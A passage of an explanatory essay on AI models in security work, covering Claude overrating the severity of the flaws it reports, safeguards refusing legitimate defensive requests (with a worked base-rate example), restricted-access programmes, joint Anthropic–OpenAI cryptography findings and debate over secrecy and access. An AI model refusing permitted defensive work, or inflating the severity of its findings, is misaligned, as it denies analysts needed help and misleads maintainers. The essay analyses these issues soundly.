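Both figures can be correct. Curl is a single program that many people have already searched for flaws, and humans may not have checked the reports sent directly to maintainers. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone else has already reported it or if the maintainer has no reason to fix it. Such reports still take up the maintainer's time. An attacker with the same 25 reports could test them and ignore the 19 false ones, but a conscientious maintainer has to work through them all.

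The models also overrate severity, as they do when they score published CVEs. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. If nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings don't help a maintainer choose what to fix first.

VulnCheck linked 442 published CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%, compared with about 1.4% of vulnerabilities in general. Garrity treats this as evidence that the discoveries are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But the rate would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, so we can't tell from it whether the project has failed or succeeded.

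### Requests that safeguards shouldn't refuse

Attackers and defenders often ask models for the same thing. An analyst may send a model a piece of malware to find out what it does, and a criminal may send the same malware to improve it. A safeguard that looks only at the request can't reliably tell the two apart. Biasini considers this the central challenge for safeguards, which should support legitimate security testing without helping criminals.

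The companies' own programmes suggest that ordinary safeguards sometimes hinder defenders. Mierczuk and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Both programmes give approved security professionals a different set of safeguards, which would be unnecessary if the ordinary ones never refused legitimate work. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programme with Glasswing in October 2026 and now has three levels of access. OpenAI also has Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which its *Security* page dates to September 2026.

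This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how often safeguards refuse defensive requests. Even a low refusal rate could affect many people. Suppose that one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and that a safeguard refuses 95% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. In a million requests, it would refuse 950 malicious ones and 19,980 legitimate ones. About 95% of the refused requests would be legitimate, even though the safeguard would handle about 98% of all requests correctly.

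These numbers are invented, but the same problem makes alert triage difficult, because attacks are rare. Checking who the user is helps because it adds information that the request doesn't contain. It also takes time and paperwork, so a large bank will probably get approval more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small program. Refusals don't always stop attackers. Biasini describes one who switched to a model without safeguards.

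### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Replacing that encryption takes years, whereas a defender can patch one program in an afternoon. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

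The companies had told the US government about the findings and consulted it about what to publish and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They did not say in the statement that they would stop the research.

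Secrecy made it harder for others to judge the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing messages. On Monday, Anthropic published a different finding, a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers consider the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, but on the same day it and two other government bodies denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

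Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts that researchers should handle such discoveries carefully, especially when people need time to assess and fix the problem, but she opposes slowing the research down (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate research would leave others free to make the same discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

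Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's argument in their statement. It supports their decision to continue, but it is harder to reconcile with their decision to keep their methods secret, because outside cryptographers can't check an attack they haven't seen or look for related weaknesses in other systems. The best argument for secrecy is that a published method would help attackers at once, while most organisations will need years to change their encryption. That argument weakens as more systems switch, or as rival laboratories find the same weaknesses.

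### Wide or restricted access?

The case for restricting the strongest models is that flaws take much longer to fix than to find, as the thousands of reported but unfixed Glasswing findings show, and attackers need only one unpatched flaw. A company can widen access later, but it can't take back a method or a set of model weights that people have already copied. Wider access would also bring maintainers more reports, many of them duplicates or false, when they can't handle the ones they already have.

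One argument for wide access is that restrictions mainly affect people who follow rules. Attackers already use ordinary models and models without safeguards, while a hospital with two security staff may not qualify for a restricted-access programme. Another argument is that more users can run more independent tests. If only a company and its partners can use a model, the public depends on them to report its errors. VulnCheck could question Anthropic's numbers because the ledger is public, and Mierczuk and colleagues could expose faulty patches because they had access to the models.

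The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends on the task. A model that summarises reports, maps techniques or explains logs gives attackers little that they can't already get, so refusing such requests would mostly hurt analysts. The case for restricting models that can find and exploit unknown flaws is much stronger, because each discovery can endanger everyone who uses the software. But restriction protects those users only if maintainers can fix the flaws during the head start it gives defenders, so the companies that run restricted-access programmes should also pay for people to review the flaw reports and write the patches.
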